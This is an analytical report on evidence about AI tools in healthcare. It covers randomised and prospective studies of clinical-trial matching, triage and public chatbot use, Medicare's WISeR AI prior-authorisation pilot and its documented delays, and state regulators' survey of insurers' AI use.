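Wu and colleagues looked for disparities between kinds of patient in their simulated coverage reviews of tongue repairs. Reviews without the tumour details show only which decision GPT-4o tends to make when the clinical facts don't settle the matter. Adding the details left much less room for disparities.

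A stronger test would use real requests and change the patient's race or neighbourhood while keeping the diagnosis, evidence and policy the same. It would also have to keep some social facts unchanged, because having no one to help at home is a legitimate reason to approve a nursing facility. Insurers have the files to run such a test, but their private bias testing is of little use to outsiders unless they publish the method and results.

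## Randomised and prospective studies with people using the tools

Changing one detail in a patient's notes shows how that detail affects a model's answer, but not how a research coordinator, nurse or worried parent will use the answer. Some people will correct a tool's mistakes, some will copy them, and some will ignore good advice. People using a chatbot at home may never give it the facts it needs.

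Researchers have used three designs to study people using these tools. In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients, charts or users get the tool, so any other differences between the groups should be due to chance. A before-and-after study compares the months before a hospital starts using the tool with the months after, so other changes over that time can be mistaken for effects of the tool. In a parallel review, staff and software work separately on the same live cases, and someone then compares or merges the results. This shows what each missed, but it can't show whether the tool makes patients better off, because there is no comparison group without it.

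### More patients found, and more enrolled

In *Manual versus AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Screening*, Unlu and colleagues (2025) followed patients as far as enrolment in a heart failure trial at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 4,476 patients to screening by staff alone or with RECTIFIER, a tool that uses a language model to check a patient's notes against the eligibility criteria. *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* reports that this tool had near-perfect accuracy on single criteria.

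Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds* describes how patients were screened and invited. In one group, staff read the charts by hand. In the other, RECTIFIER screened the charts and staff quickly reviewed the patients it had flagged as eligible. Callers who did not know which group a patient was in then invited the eligible patients to take part. The group sizes below come from Becker's Hospital Review's *Mass General Brigham tool streamlines heart trial enrollment*, and the percentages from HealthDay's *AI-Assisted Screening Tool Speeds Trial Eligibility Determination* (2025).

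| | With RECTIFIER | Staff alone |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 2,242 | 2,234 |
| Found eligible | 458 (20.4%) | 284 (12.7%) |
| Enrolled | 35 (1.6%) | 19 (0.9%) |

Randomisation should have given both groups nearly the same share of eligible patients. If that share was at least 20.4%, the staff working alone missed or had not yet reached about 170 eligible patients when the study ended. Much of the tool's advantage may be speed, since both groups had the same fixed period and the main outcome was the time taken to establish eligibility.

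The extra patients do not seem to have been poor candidates. About 7.6% of the eligible patients in the RECTIFIER group enrolled, compared with 6.7% in the other group. If the tool had added unsuitable people to the list, the RECTIFIER group's share should have been lower.

Unlu told Mass General Brigham that AI could almost halve the time a trial needs to fill its places, but the enrolment counts are too small to be sure of that. The enrolment rate was 1.8 times as high with the tool, with a 95% confidence interval, calculated from the raw counts, of about 1.05 to 3.2. The researchers found no significant differences by race, gender or ethnicity among the enrolled patients, but with only 54 patients, the comparison could have detected only a large difference.

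Staff did the extra review only for patients whom RECTIFIER had accepted. The trial therefore does not show how many eligible patients the tool rejected, although it does show that the combined process found more people than manual screening did. Three of the researchers, including Unlu, reported that they had recently acquired shares in the company AIwithCare.

### Cancer research staff with and without help

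*Human-AI teaming to improve accuracy and efficiency* (Parikh, Kolla and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised comparison using the past charts of 355 patients with lung or colorectal cancer. Trained research staff reviewed charts either alone or with a language model's help. The trial had a non-inferiority design, so it mainly tested whether the help made staff appreciably less accurate. Staff were more accurate with help (76.5%) than without it (71.1%). Reviews took about the same time, averaging 37.4 minutes with help and 37.8 without.

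The averages combine criteria on which AI help had very different effects. In *How Human-AI Teams Can Transform Clinical Trial Eligibility*, Parikh reports that staff were 81% accurate on biomarkers without help and 91% accurate with it. Biomarkers are the molecular features of a tumour that many trials require. Help made staff less accurate on performance status, a rating of how well a patient copes with daily activities. This may be because a biomarker result is usually a definite finding in the chart, whereas performance status is partly a clinician's impression.

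Parikh reports that when the software was badly wrong, staff who used it did worse than staff who worked alone (automation bias). When the software was right but staff doubted it, the team did worse than the software alone, which Parikh calls confirmation bias. Parikh suspects that staff used the time they saved on searching to check the software's answers, and that this may have protected them from relying on it too much.

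According to Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials*, staff working with the software outperformed both the staff alone and the software alone, which was less accurate than the staff. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 studies of people working with AI in healthcare. AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but teams outperformed both the clinician and the AI less often than expected. Teams did better when clinicians weighed the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the clinician or the AI handed the case to the other.

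The same review describes a related randomised test, whose first author was Parikh's co-author Guido, in which teams matched the accuracy of manual review in much less time. This result is almost the reverse of the one above, so a cancer centre can't assume that buying such software will save time.

Winship also quotes Parikh's estimate that the gain in accuracy could allow a busy centre to screen 10 to 20 more patients each week and offer a trial to at least one more patient a day. This is an extrapolation, because staff reviewed old charts and nobody contacted patients. Mendel.ai, an AI company, paid for the study, though Winship states that the company had no role in the design or analysis.

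### TrialGPT 2.0 on past cases

The September 2026 evaluation of TrialGPT 2.0 combined several designs. Fang and colleagues began with 288 past cases from five American recruitment programmes. For 188 of them, clinicians judged up to ten trials that the tool had rated "highly recommended". The tool's first choice was worth recommending in 88% of these cases, and the list contained at least one such trial in 91%. (The paper's abstract attributes the 91% to all 288 cases, but the calculation leaves out the 100 from the National Cancer Institute.)

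This result is weaker evidence of how well the tool searches than it appears. Of the 188 cases, 144 came from a radiotherapy programme at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center that had only 17 trials to choose from. The clinicians reviewed an average of 2.3 trials per case, and the 91% figure excludes suitable trials that the tool had rated lower.

A stricter experiment used the 100 National Cancer Institute cases. Each patient was paired with the same nine possible trials, making 900 patient-trial pairs. One clinician reviewed the first 50 patients with TrialGPT's help and the other 50 without it, and a second clinician did the opposite. This kept a naturally fast or careful reviewer from distorting the comparison.

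| Who judged the 900 pairs | Agreed with reference answer | Unsuitable trial rated highly recommended | Suitable trial rated low fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrialGPT alone | 89.0% | 8 | 3 |
| Clinicians without help | 94.2% | 14 | 2 |
| Clinicians with help | 94.0% | 1 | 4 |

Help left overall agreement unchanged but reduced severe reversals, the errors in the last two columns, from 16 to 5. The whole reduction came from clinicians recommending fewer unsuitable trials. Severe misses, which deprive a patient of an option, rose from two to four. With such small numbers the rise could easily be chance, but there is no sign that help protects patients from missed trials.

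TrialGPT's answers differed from the reference answers on 99 pairs, and those of the clinicians who used it differed on 54, so the clinicians had not simply copied it. TrialGPT scored 89%, but a tool that called every trial a low fit would have scored 80%. The reference answers were biased towards the clinicians, because Fang and colleagues built them from three reviews of each pair, two of which were the reviews being scored. A fourth clinician settled disagreements.

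The paper reports that average decision time fell by 55%, from 129.8 to 58.4 seconds per patient. These times exclude reading the patient's notes. If reading took two minutes with or without the tool, the total time saved would be about 29%. Using the tool, clinicians spent roughly six and a half seconds on each trial, which left little time to compare its explanation with the record. In a questionnaire, reviewers who responded rated the tool 3.85 out of 5 for efficiency, well below its 4.54 for usability.

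An earlier test of the original TrialGPT was far too small to settle such questions. In *Matching patients to clinical trials with large language models* (Jin and colleagues, 2024), two doctors judged six partly invented patients against six trials. They were right on 35 of 36 patient-trial pairs (97.2%) with TrialGPT's help and 33 (91.7%) without it.

### Two lists in front of a tumour board

From February to July 2026, the University of Illinois tumour board ran a parallel review in which its usual reviewers and TrialGPT 2.0 worked from the same summary of each of 27 live cases. Of the board's 54 final recommendations, TrialGPT alone had found 37, the reviewers alone had found nine, and both had found eight. The number of patients with at least one recommended trial rose from 11 to 21.

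TrialGPT proposed 339 trials, about 13 per patient, and the board recommended 45 of them. The board judged patients ineligible for only 12 of the rest. Patients seemed eligible for the other 282, but the board did not consider these worth pursuing, for example because standard treatment was better or because an intensive regimen would have been too hard on a frail patient. A tool that checked only eligibility would have been right about nearly all of these trials but given the board little help in choosing among them.

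The overlap between the lists gives a rough idea of how many trials both searches missed. The reviewers found 17 of the recommended trials, and TrialGPT found eight of those 17, or 47%. If TrialGPT's 45 recommended trials were also 47% of all those the board would have recommended, the total would be about 96, and both searches would have missed 42. This estimate assumes that the two searches were independent and that every trial was equally easy to find, neither of which is quite true. Because the overlap is only eight trials, the total could be barely above the 54 already found or well over 100.

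A parallel review can also make the software look better than it is. Reviewers who know that a tool is searching alongside them may search less thoroughly, and a longer list is more likely to include a good option. A hospital could rule this out by randomly assigning cases to a board with or without the tool.

For three patients, all of the final recommendations came from the human reviewers, and each time TrialGPT had read the criteria too literally.

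- It excluded one patient from a trial of first-line treatment because of earlier chemotherapy. Doctors had given that chemotherapy when they mistook the lung tumour for the spread of a different cancer, so the lung cancer itself was effectively untreated.
- It rejected a trial that suited another patient's biomarkers, because the protocol required the cancer to have progressed on a particular drug with no other treatment since. The patient had received another treatment in the meantime.
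- It ranked relevant trials low for a patient with poor performance status and severe illnesses, including advanced dementia.

The first is clearly an error of understanding. The other two are less clear, because the staff running those trials might have applied the protocol just as literally and turned the patient away. Following the patients through screening would have answered this, but Fang and colleagues followed them only as far as the board's recommendation. They did not measure how many patients their doctors contacted, how many entered a trial, or how they fared.

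*Agentic systems in computational pathology* describes a larger prospective evaluation, by Loaiza-Bonilla and colleagues, of another matching system, covering 3,804 patients. Oncologists confirmed 17,912 of 23,912 suggested pairs of patient and trial. The median screening time was about 30 minutes, compared with about 120 for manual review. Like the smaller study, this one did not measure benefit to patients.

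#### A public benchmark

Hospitals can't share most of these records, so Fang and colleagues also released NIH-TrialBench, a set of 126 invented patient cases. Investigators at 11 NIH institutes and centres, 24 in all, wrote each case to fit a particular trial, which a matching tool has to find among 1,373.

TrialGPT 2.0 put the intended trial in its top ten 70% of the time, averaged over the institutes. The original version did so 54% of the time, ChatGPT with GPT-5.5 Thinking 43%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash 21%. The comparison with the two chatbots is uneven because they had to search the NIH's registry themselves, while TrialGPT already had the trials loaded.

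For 95% of the invented patients, TrialGPT's top ten included at least one trial that clinicians would recommend. The gap between 95% and 70% shows how lenient this measure is, since a list can pass with one reasonable trial and still omit the one the patient's description was written to match. These descriptions are probably easier to match than real notes because they were written with the trial in mind.

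### Triage nurses with a numerical tool

Language models have been tested much less with staff in emergency departments. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) describes existing triage evaluations as comparisons with past records. In a prospective study, *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* (Aygun, Imdat and Dalgic, 2026), nurses, specialists, ChatGPT 4o and Grok 3 rated children who came to an Istanbul emergency department in March and April 2025. The study compared these ratings, so it does not show how nurses' ratings change after they see a model's suggestion.

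In *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (2026), Taylor and colleagues studied that kind of change at three emergency departments in one American health system. The tool is a set of numerical prediction models, not a language model. It uses age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, known illnesses and how the patient arrived to estimate the risk of three outcomes: death or intensive care, emergency surgery, and admission to hospital. The software turns these risks into a suggested triage level from 1 to 5 with a short explanation, and the nurse may accept or reject the suggestion. The results can suggest how nurses respond to advice on a screen, but they are not evidence that a language model would give good advice.

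The departments introduced the tool at different times between May 2021 and April 2023, and the researchers compared the 180 days before each introduction with the 180 days after. The share of patients rated level 4 or 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, while the share rated level 3 fell from 48.8% to 39.7%. The median stay fell by 19 minutes, from 311 to 292, and the researchers attributed 15.6 of those minutes to the tool after adjusting for other differences.

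Fewer level 3 ratings could be an improvement, since level 3 patients often wait a long time and many departments have a faster route for levels 4 and 5. But a before-and-after study can't easily separate a change in the nurses' ratings from a change in the patients. The number of patients rated level 1 or 2 barely changed (22,769 before and 22,721 after), although total visits grew by more than 7,000, so some of the shift may come from additional patients with minor complaints. The two periods also fall in different halves of the year and can differ in flu and other seasonal illness. The staggered introduction reduces these problems somewhat, because a single outside event would be unlikely to affect all three departments at the same stage.

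Shorter stays do not show that the new ratings were safe either. Moving some patients to level 4 corrects an error if the nurses had been rating too many as urgent, but it would harm a patient who was seriously ill. To check safety, researchers would need to look at what happened to the patients whose level the tool had lowered.

*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* is an economic analysis of the same visits, and some of its authors work for the vendor. It reports that the shorter stays could make room for 9.6% more visits. But its formula holds total hours of care constant, so stays that are 5% shorter would make room for only about 5% more. It estimates that the hospitals' operating margin would rise by $12.6 million if most costs stay fixed when more patients come, but by only $0.9 million if every visit costs the same.

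*Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system*, a pilot study in *Nature Medicine*, tested a tool in another emergency department. A summary of the study reports that the system was safe to introduce but that clinicians used it less and less over four weeks.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), an Oxford-led study, randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to four groups. Three groups consulted a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

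Each participant read up to two of ten scenarios, each written as if the participant were the patient. They named the medical conditions they thought relevant and chose between self-care, a routine doctor's appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. Three physicians had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

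| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Named one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right level of care, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their answers and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better or worse than the control group at choosing the level of care, but the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, a significant difference. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

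The knowledge got lost in two places. Some of it never came up in conversation because participants left out facts the model needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the relevant information. In seven of those, the participant supplied more later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. Even when the chatbot named a relevant condition, participants often left it out of their final answers. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants gave an average of 1.33 in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were hardly better at picking the right suggestions than if they had chosen at random.

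The chatbots also made mistakes. Two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Tests without real users would not have predicted these results. The models often scored above 80% on medical exam questions about conditions for which fewer than 20% of participants gave the right answer. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time. Their scores on individual scenarios only weakly predicted those of real people, and their scores for naming conditions were unrelated to real people's. This is a reason for caution about simulated interviews like those in *ELICITED*, which Zhu and colleagues built from emergency records.

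The models date from 2024, and current ones may ask better questions and give clearer advice. Better medical knowledge alone would not help much, because the models already named a relevant condition more than 90% of the time when given the whole scenario. The participants were also not ill, so the experiment can't show whether a frightened person with real chest pain would describe it more fully or less coherently than someone working from a script. Using the chatbots made no detectable difference to people's decisions about care, and the models' own choices were wrong over 40% of the time on average.

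### How much bad advice people accept

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) measured over-reliance by having 46 physicians answer medical questions before and after seeing a language model's answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and helpful changes of mind outnumbered harmful ones by nearly five to one. Physicians who had been wrong adopted the model's answer 64.3% of the time when it was right, but those who had been right abandoned their correct answer 35.4% of the time when the model was wrong.

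Those two rates can be used to estimate how accurate a tool must be to help at all. Let s be the share of cases that staff get right alone and t the share that the tool gets right. Assume that the tool is equally accurate on the cases staff get right and the cases they get wrong. The tool then corrects (1 − s) × t × 0.643 of all cases and introduces errors in s × (1 − t) × 0.354. For staff who are right 71% of the time, corrections outnumber new errors once the tool is about 57% accurate. For staff who are right 90% of the time, the tool must be about 83% accurate, because they have fewer errors to correct and more right answers to lose. If the tool is weakest on the cases that people also find hard, it must be even more accurate overall.

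This may be what happened with performance status in the cancer trial, where help lowered accuracy even though it raised the average over all criteria. A single overall score would have hidden this drop, so studies need to measure a tool's effect on its users separately for each kind of judgement. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) includes users' over-reliance and unclear points of clinician oversight among the measurable risks of triage tools for patients, though its tests used cases built from old records instead of live patients.

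The experiment with 46 physicians is the most relevant of these studies to prior authorisation, because an insurer's physician may also read a tool's suggestion before deciding. If insurers' physicians abandoned correct judgements at the same rate, about a third of the correct approvals that a tool wrongly opposed would become denials. They may behave differently, however, because they work under time targets, follow a written policy and see only the file the clinic sent. The physicians in the experiment had also given their own answer before they saw the model's, whereas a reviewer who sees a suggested denial on opening a file has not yet formed a judgement.

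## Medicare's WISeR programme: records of a deployed system

Since 1 January 2026, the US government has paid private companies to review real pre-authorisation requests with the help of AI. The pilot, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), runs in six states. It covers traditional Medicare, which the government runs, but not private Medicare Advantage plans. In March, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) for documents about the pilot. It has so far obtained about 1,800 pages, which include a good deal of information about late decisions but very little about incorrect ones.

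### What needs approval, and who decides

Traditional Medicare used to require advance approval for only a few things, such as implanted spinal stimulators and recurring ambulance rides. Tahir (2026) reports in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that WISeR adds 13 services that the administration considers prone to fraud or misuse. They include steroid injections for back pain, fusion of neck vertebrae, certain nerve stimulators and knee procedures, and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. Emergency and inpatient-only services are exempt. Terzo (2026) estimates in *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review* that the pilot could affect 6.4 million people. The rules depend on where treatment takes place, so they also apply to visitors from other states.

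Each state has one contractor. The Blue Yankee's *Tech "Doctors" Coming Soon* lists them as Cohere Health (Texas), Genzeon (New Jersey), Humata Health (Oklahoma), Innovaccer (Ohio), Virtix (Washington) and Zyter (Arizona). CMS wanted companies that had managed prior authorisation for other insurers, and invited them to use AI and machine learning. EFF points out that little is known about how the tools work or what data they were trained on. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a contractor uses a language model, a numerical score or fixed rules, or at which step it does so.

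A clinic can ask for approval before treatment, or treat the patient first and let the contractor review the claim before Medicare pays. A clinic that asks first sends its request to the contractor directly or through the regional company that processes Medicare claims. The contractor compares the clinic's documents with Medicare's existing coverage rules and should answer within three days. It can approve the request (a "provisional affirmation") or deny it (a "non-affirmation"). A clinician must review every denial, but no such rule seems to apply to approvals, so software may be able to approve a request alone.

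After a denial, the clinic can resubmit the request as often as it likes and ask for a call between doctors, according to McDermott+'s *Three key takeaways from the CMS Innovation Center’s new WISeR Model*. It can also treat the patient anyway and appeal when Medicare refuses to pay. CMS planned to exempt clinics that had at least 90% of their requests approved, but the threshold seems to be lower in practice, since Virtix Health announced one-year exemptions in June for those averaging 80% or more, in *WISeR Model*.

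### How a contractor earns money

CMS pays contractors a share of the savings from requests that "did not result in a paid claim", a phrase PYA's *Is WISeR Wise?* quotes from the agency's call for applicants. To calculate the payment for each qualifying denial, CMS starts with average Medicare spending on that service in the region, then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the contractor's quality score. Terzo puts the contractor's share at up to 20%.

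Ignoring the discount, if a procedure costs Medicare $1,000 on average, a contractor with a 20% rate earns $200 for a denial that stands and nothing for an approval. By contrast, the regional companies that normally process Medicare claims recover the cost of their reviews whatever they decide.

CMS has several safeguards against unjustified denials. A contractor loses its payment for a case if a resubmission or an appeal succeeds. When a clinic resubmits a request, CMS can hold the payment back for up to a year, according to the National Law Review. Contractors also bear the cost of processing resubmissions and receive only one payment per beneficiary, according to a Q&A published by Warren County, New Jersey. CMS audits decisions and may remove a contractor that is often wrong. DLA Piper (2026) reports that CMS argues contractors therefore have an incentive to get each decision right the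 first time.

This works for the denials that clinics contest. If clinics get 30% of wrongful denials reversed, each wrongful denial in the example still earns the contractor $140 on average, less the cost of the clinician's review and any resubmissions. EFF found in CMS's data guide that low quality scores reduce payments by only 5–10%, which would leave $126 to $133. Clinics may contest a larger share of denials in WISeR than in Medicare Advantage, where most go unchallenged, because resubmitting a request is easier than appealing. The threat of removal could be a stronger deterrent if CMS's audits catch enough of the errors that clinics don't contest.

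### How long patients waited

On 8 September 2026, EFF published its first batch of records, about 1,000 pages, with commentary in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026). Status reports from the first few months show that contractors missed the 72-hour target on what EFF calls "a significant number" of requests. One request had gone unanswered for 83 days, though a single case doesn't show the typical wait. Contractors began accepting requests on 5 January, so this wait must have lasted until at least 29 March, beyond the programme's opening weeks.

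The second batch of records added more than 800 pages, including letters from CMS to four of the six contractors. Cohen and Guariglia (2026) introduced it on 27 October in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*. The table draws on Hanson's account of the letters in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*, published in November.

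| Date of letter (2026) | Contractor | CMS's complaint | Company's written reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | Genzeon | 459 cases awaited a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and had fixed most of the causes |
| 20 February | Innovaccer | Online portal, due on 5 January and then 5 February, still did not work | None released |
| 27 February | Zyter | No decision letters had gone to clinics or patients | Problems were technical and did not affect clinical review; deadlines met as of 28 February |
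| 17 March | Virtix | Decision letters were blank or incomplete, and "denial patterns" raised questions | None released |

Genzeon's 459 cases are hard to interpret without knowing how many requests it received. They would mean near-collapse if it received 600, but a modest backlog if it received 20,000. CMS threatened to withhold Innovaccer's payments if the company missed the deadlines for its corrective plan. CMS later ordered Virtix to submit a plan too, because it had missed the required turnaround times. Health Care Uncovered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program* called that order the agency's first acknowledgement of the pilot's failures. The letters show that CMS had been complaining to contractors privately since at least February.

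Most of the published figures on longer waits come from Washington state, where Virtix reviews the requests. In April, the state hospital association surveyed three hospital systems with 16 hospitals in total and found that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to have within about two weeks. OPB's *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program* (2026) reports that authorisations at the University of Washington's four hospitals were taking 15 to 20 days, up from one to three. Hospitals supplied these figures, and their association has criticised the pilot. CMS's action against Virtix supports the finding that waits have grown, but the figures may not apply to Texas or Oklahoma.

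### How many requests contractors denied

The published denial counts conflict. EFF, citing a status report of 30 March, states that two contractors denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. Terzo, writing about the same release of records, gives 5,944 denials by two contractors in three months. Neither explains the difference. The counts may cover different contractors or define a denial differently. Both indicate that contractors denied thousands of requests. Neither source gives the total number of requests, so a denial rate for the pilot cannot be calculated from them.

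According to EFF, Virtix denied more requests than it approved in those months. Medicare Advantage plans denied only 7.7% of requests in 2024, but the comparison is unfair to Virtix because WISeR covers only services where CMS expected to find waste. Clinics can also resubmit freely, so one patient can account for several denials. Virtix's blank letters may have added to its denials, since a clinic that doesn't know what was missing may send the same incomplete request again.

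In Texas, contractors initially approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after human review, according to a *Washington Post* analysis summarised by AASM, a sleep medicine association. Out of every 100 requests, 38 were not approved at first, and 22 of those (58%) were approved later. If the software proposed denying those 38, human reviewers overturned most of its proposals, which would count against its accuracy but would be good evidence that reviewers did not simply follow it. If the software only referred to reviewers the cases it could not approve, the 62% measures how much work it automated, and none of the 38 need be an error. Some clinics may also have sent missing documents after the initial decision. The summary doesn't include enough detail to show which of these happened.

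Ohio's early approvals may have involved no judgement. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. It said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready, because CMS had decided not to delay the start. A status report of 6 April still listed unfinished features. Including Ohio's early months in an approval rate for the whole pilot would make reviews in the other states look more lenient than they were.

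### Which failures involve AI

Several of the documented failures are ordinary software faults that could also occur at an insurer that used no AI. Innovaccer's portal did not open on time, and Zyter blamed technical problems for its missing letters. In Washington, Virtix had designed its portal for individuals rather than organisations. OPB reports that if a hospital employee was off sick, colleagues could not follow up that person's cases.

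Much less is known about the contractors' staffing. Genzeon's decision letters may have been late because no clinician had reviewed the cases, or because someone had decided them and the system had failed to send the results. Hospitals reported hiring extra people to handle the paperwork. EFF also asks whether the contractors' reviewers have enough time and authority to overrule the software, according to The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026). This matters because the main safeguard is a clinician's signature on each denial, and the physicians in the reliance experiment described earlier gave up about a third of their correct answers when a model contradicted them.

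Paperwork can be missing because the clinic didn't send it or because the reviewer didn't find it. Jennifer Valle, who supervises insurance requests at an Oklahoma radiology practice, told Tahir that reviewers sometimes overlook information and ask for scans that are already in the file. This is one of the complaints most likely to involve AI, since finding a report in a long file is the kind of task that contractors would give to software. But a hurried person could also miss a scan, or the reviewer's system could fail to load it.

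The payment rule gives contractors a motive to deny requests, but the records do not show that any of them acted on it. All six work under the same rule, yet Virtix denied more than half of its requests while Innovaccer planned to approve everything, which would have earned it nothing. The rule alone can't explain that difference. A better test would be whether a contractor denied expensive requests more often than cheap ones with equally good evidence. Because denying an expensive service pays more, that pattern would suggest that money was influencing the contractor's decisions.

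The published records therefore don't show whether an AI error caused any of these failures. CMS's letter to Virtix about "denial patterns" might concern the software's recommendations, but it could equally concern the people reviewing them or the instructions those people were given. Determining which would require CMS to publish, for a sample of cases, what the software recommended, what the clinician decided and how long the clinician spent on the file. The claim that Zyter's problems did not affect clinical review comes from the company itself.

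### The agency's case

Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, so they can earn more by providing more care. CMS has cited an estimate that waste accounts for about 25% of US health spending. In *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, Yaver (2026) opposes WISeR but accepts that low-value care is a real problem and may cost over $100 billion a year. Yaver objects that the programme puts new obstacles in front of older people who need care. CMS replies that the pilot does not change what Medicare covers or how much it pays, and that licensed clinicians decide every denial.

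CMS's notice in the Federal Register (2025) reports that earlier prior authorisation schemes considerably reduced Medicare spending on the services they covered. For repeated, scheduled ambulance rides, the agency found no harm to access or quality, judged by measures such as emergency visits and hospital stays. This is reasonable evidence that prior authorisation can save money without obvious harm. But the decisions were made by regional claims companies that had no share in the savings, so the results can't show whether adding AI and a payment for each denial is safe.

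A fall in spending under WISeR will be hard to interpret too. CMS set a flat price of $127.14 per square centimetre for skin substitutes on the day the pilot began. The agency expects this to cut spending on them by 90% and save nearly $20 billion a year, according to Think Global Health. In a comparison of the six states before and after January 2026, some of that saving would appear to come from WISeR. Comparing them with other states over the same period would largely avoid the problem, assuming the new price applies there too. Even then, a saving would not show that the denied treatments were unnecessary, because Medicare saves as much by denying a treatment the patient needs.

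In May 2026, the GAO, Congress's auditing agency, concluded that the notice launching WISeR was a rule that CMS should have submitted to Congress first. It found that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the companies. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal the pilot. The House Appropriations Committee had earlier approved a bill to cut off the pilot's funding, but the bill stalled. A temporary spending law that expires on 11 December has kept WISeR running, and Congress could revisit the pilot's funding in the next spending law.

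### What is missing for a judgement of accuracy

The published records contain no independent re-review of whether individual decisions were right. Such a review would need a random sample of both approvals and denials from each contractor, because a contractor that approved everything would make no wrongful denials but would let through all the waste that CMS set out to stop.

The work would be manageable. If clinicians re-reviewed 400 of one contractor's denials and judged 10% of them wrong, the 95% confidence interval would be about 7% to 13%. Re-reviewing 400 denials and 400 approvals for each of the six contractors would take 4,800 reviews. CMS already audits whether decisions follow Medicare's coverage rules. Publishing the results for each contractor would be a quick first step, though the agency would be assessing its own programme. In a June letter released by the Office of Rep.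 DelBene (2026), House Democrats complained that CMS had not published comprehensive data on the pilot.

There is even less evidence about patients. Hanson notes that the letters to the contractors do not show how individual patients fared. In feedback forms from March, some Ohio clinics described patients crying in pain while they waited. A New Jersey doctor told Tahir that by the time approval arrived, one patient had gone to hospital for more expensive care. These accounts are credible, but they come from people who chose to complain, so they can't show how common such harm is.

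CMS plans to monitor adverse events, hospital stays and deaths, according to Federal Budget IQ. These measures suit ambulance rides better than back injections, because someone who waits an extra six weeks for an injection will probably not die or enter hospital but may spend those weeks in severe pain. A useful evaluation would also record pain, mobility, painkiller use and whether the patient eventually had the treatment. Hospital stays and deaths would be more informative if CMS extended the pilot to more urgent care. A June 2025 planning document lists cancer treatment, air ambulances and MRI scans as possible additions, and for some of these a delay like those in Washington could be fatal.

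Some of the programme's effects will not appear in counts of denials. Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer, drives two and a half hours every quarter for a spinal injection. In February his clinic told him on arrival that he now needed approval, and he had to return about a month later, so one injection took ten hours of driving. He told Tahir that he might go to Kansas for future treatment. If he does, Medicare will still pay for the injection, but WISeR's records will include one fewer request from Oklahoma.

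## Private insurers: surveys, court cases and rules

Private insurers do not have to release records like those EFF obtained about WISeR. Outsiders know about insurers' tools mainly from a survey by state regulators and from lawsuits, and neither source shows how often a tool wrongly approves or denies treatment.

### The commissioners' survey

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) is the organisation of US state insurance regulators. In October 2024, 16 states sent a questionnaire to health insurers that collected over $250 million in premiums in 2023 or held a large share of a local market. According to NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, 93 companies answered and 78 (84%) used AI.

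That 84% includes any use, even marketing and fraud detection. The regulators also counted technology much older than language models, such as generalised linear models, a family of standard statistical methods (Humphreys, 2025, *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*). The survey covered individual, group and student policies, but not Medicare Advantage or plans that employers fund themselves.

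The answers on prior authorisation are more informative. The table covers the 76 companies that sell individual policies.

| Task | Using, planning or exploring AI | Already in use |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a treatment needs authorisation | 26 | 7 |
| Reviewing requests for approval | 52 | 29 |
| Reviewing requests for denial | 9 | 4 |
| Other prior-authorisation work | 20 | 9 |

Four companies in the survey (5%) were using AI to deny requests, compared with 29 (38%) using it to approve them. The survey's executive summary states that 12% use AI for denials, but this figure includes companies that were only planning or exploring it.

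AI probably influences denials at more than four companies. One insurer described a model that either approves a request or passes it to a person. Others were using or exploring software that finds or summarises the relevant parts of a medical record. Reviewers may be more willing to deny a request when they receive it because software did not approve it, or when they read only the passages that software selected.

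Of the 84 companies that answered questions about testing their models, 69 (82%) reported that they documented the accuracy of the models' results, 63 (75%) that they tested the results for bias, and 59 (70%) that they audited the models. At least six of the 84 were not yet using AI, so some of the "no" answers may come from companies with nothing to test.

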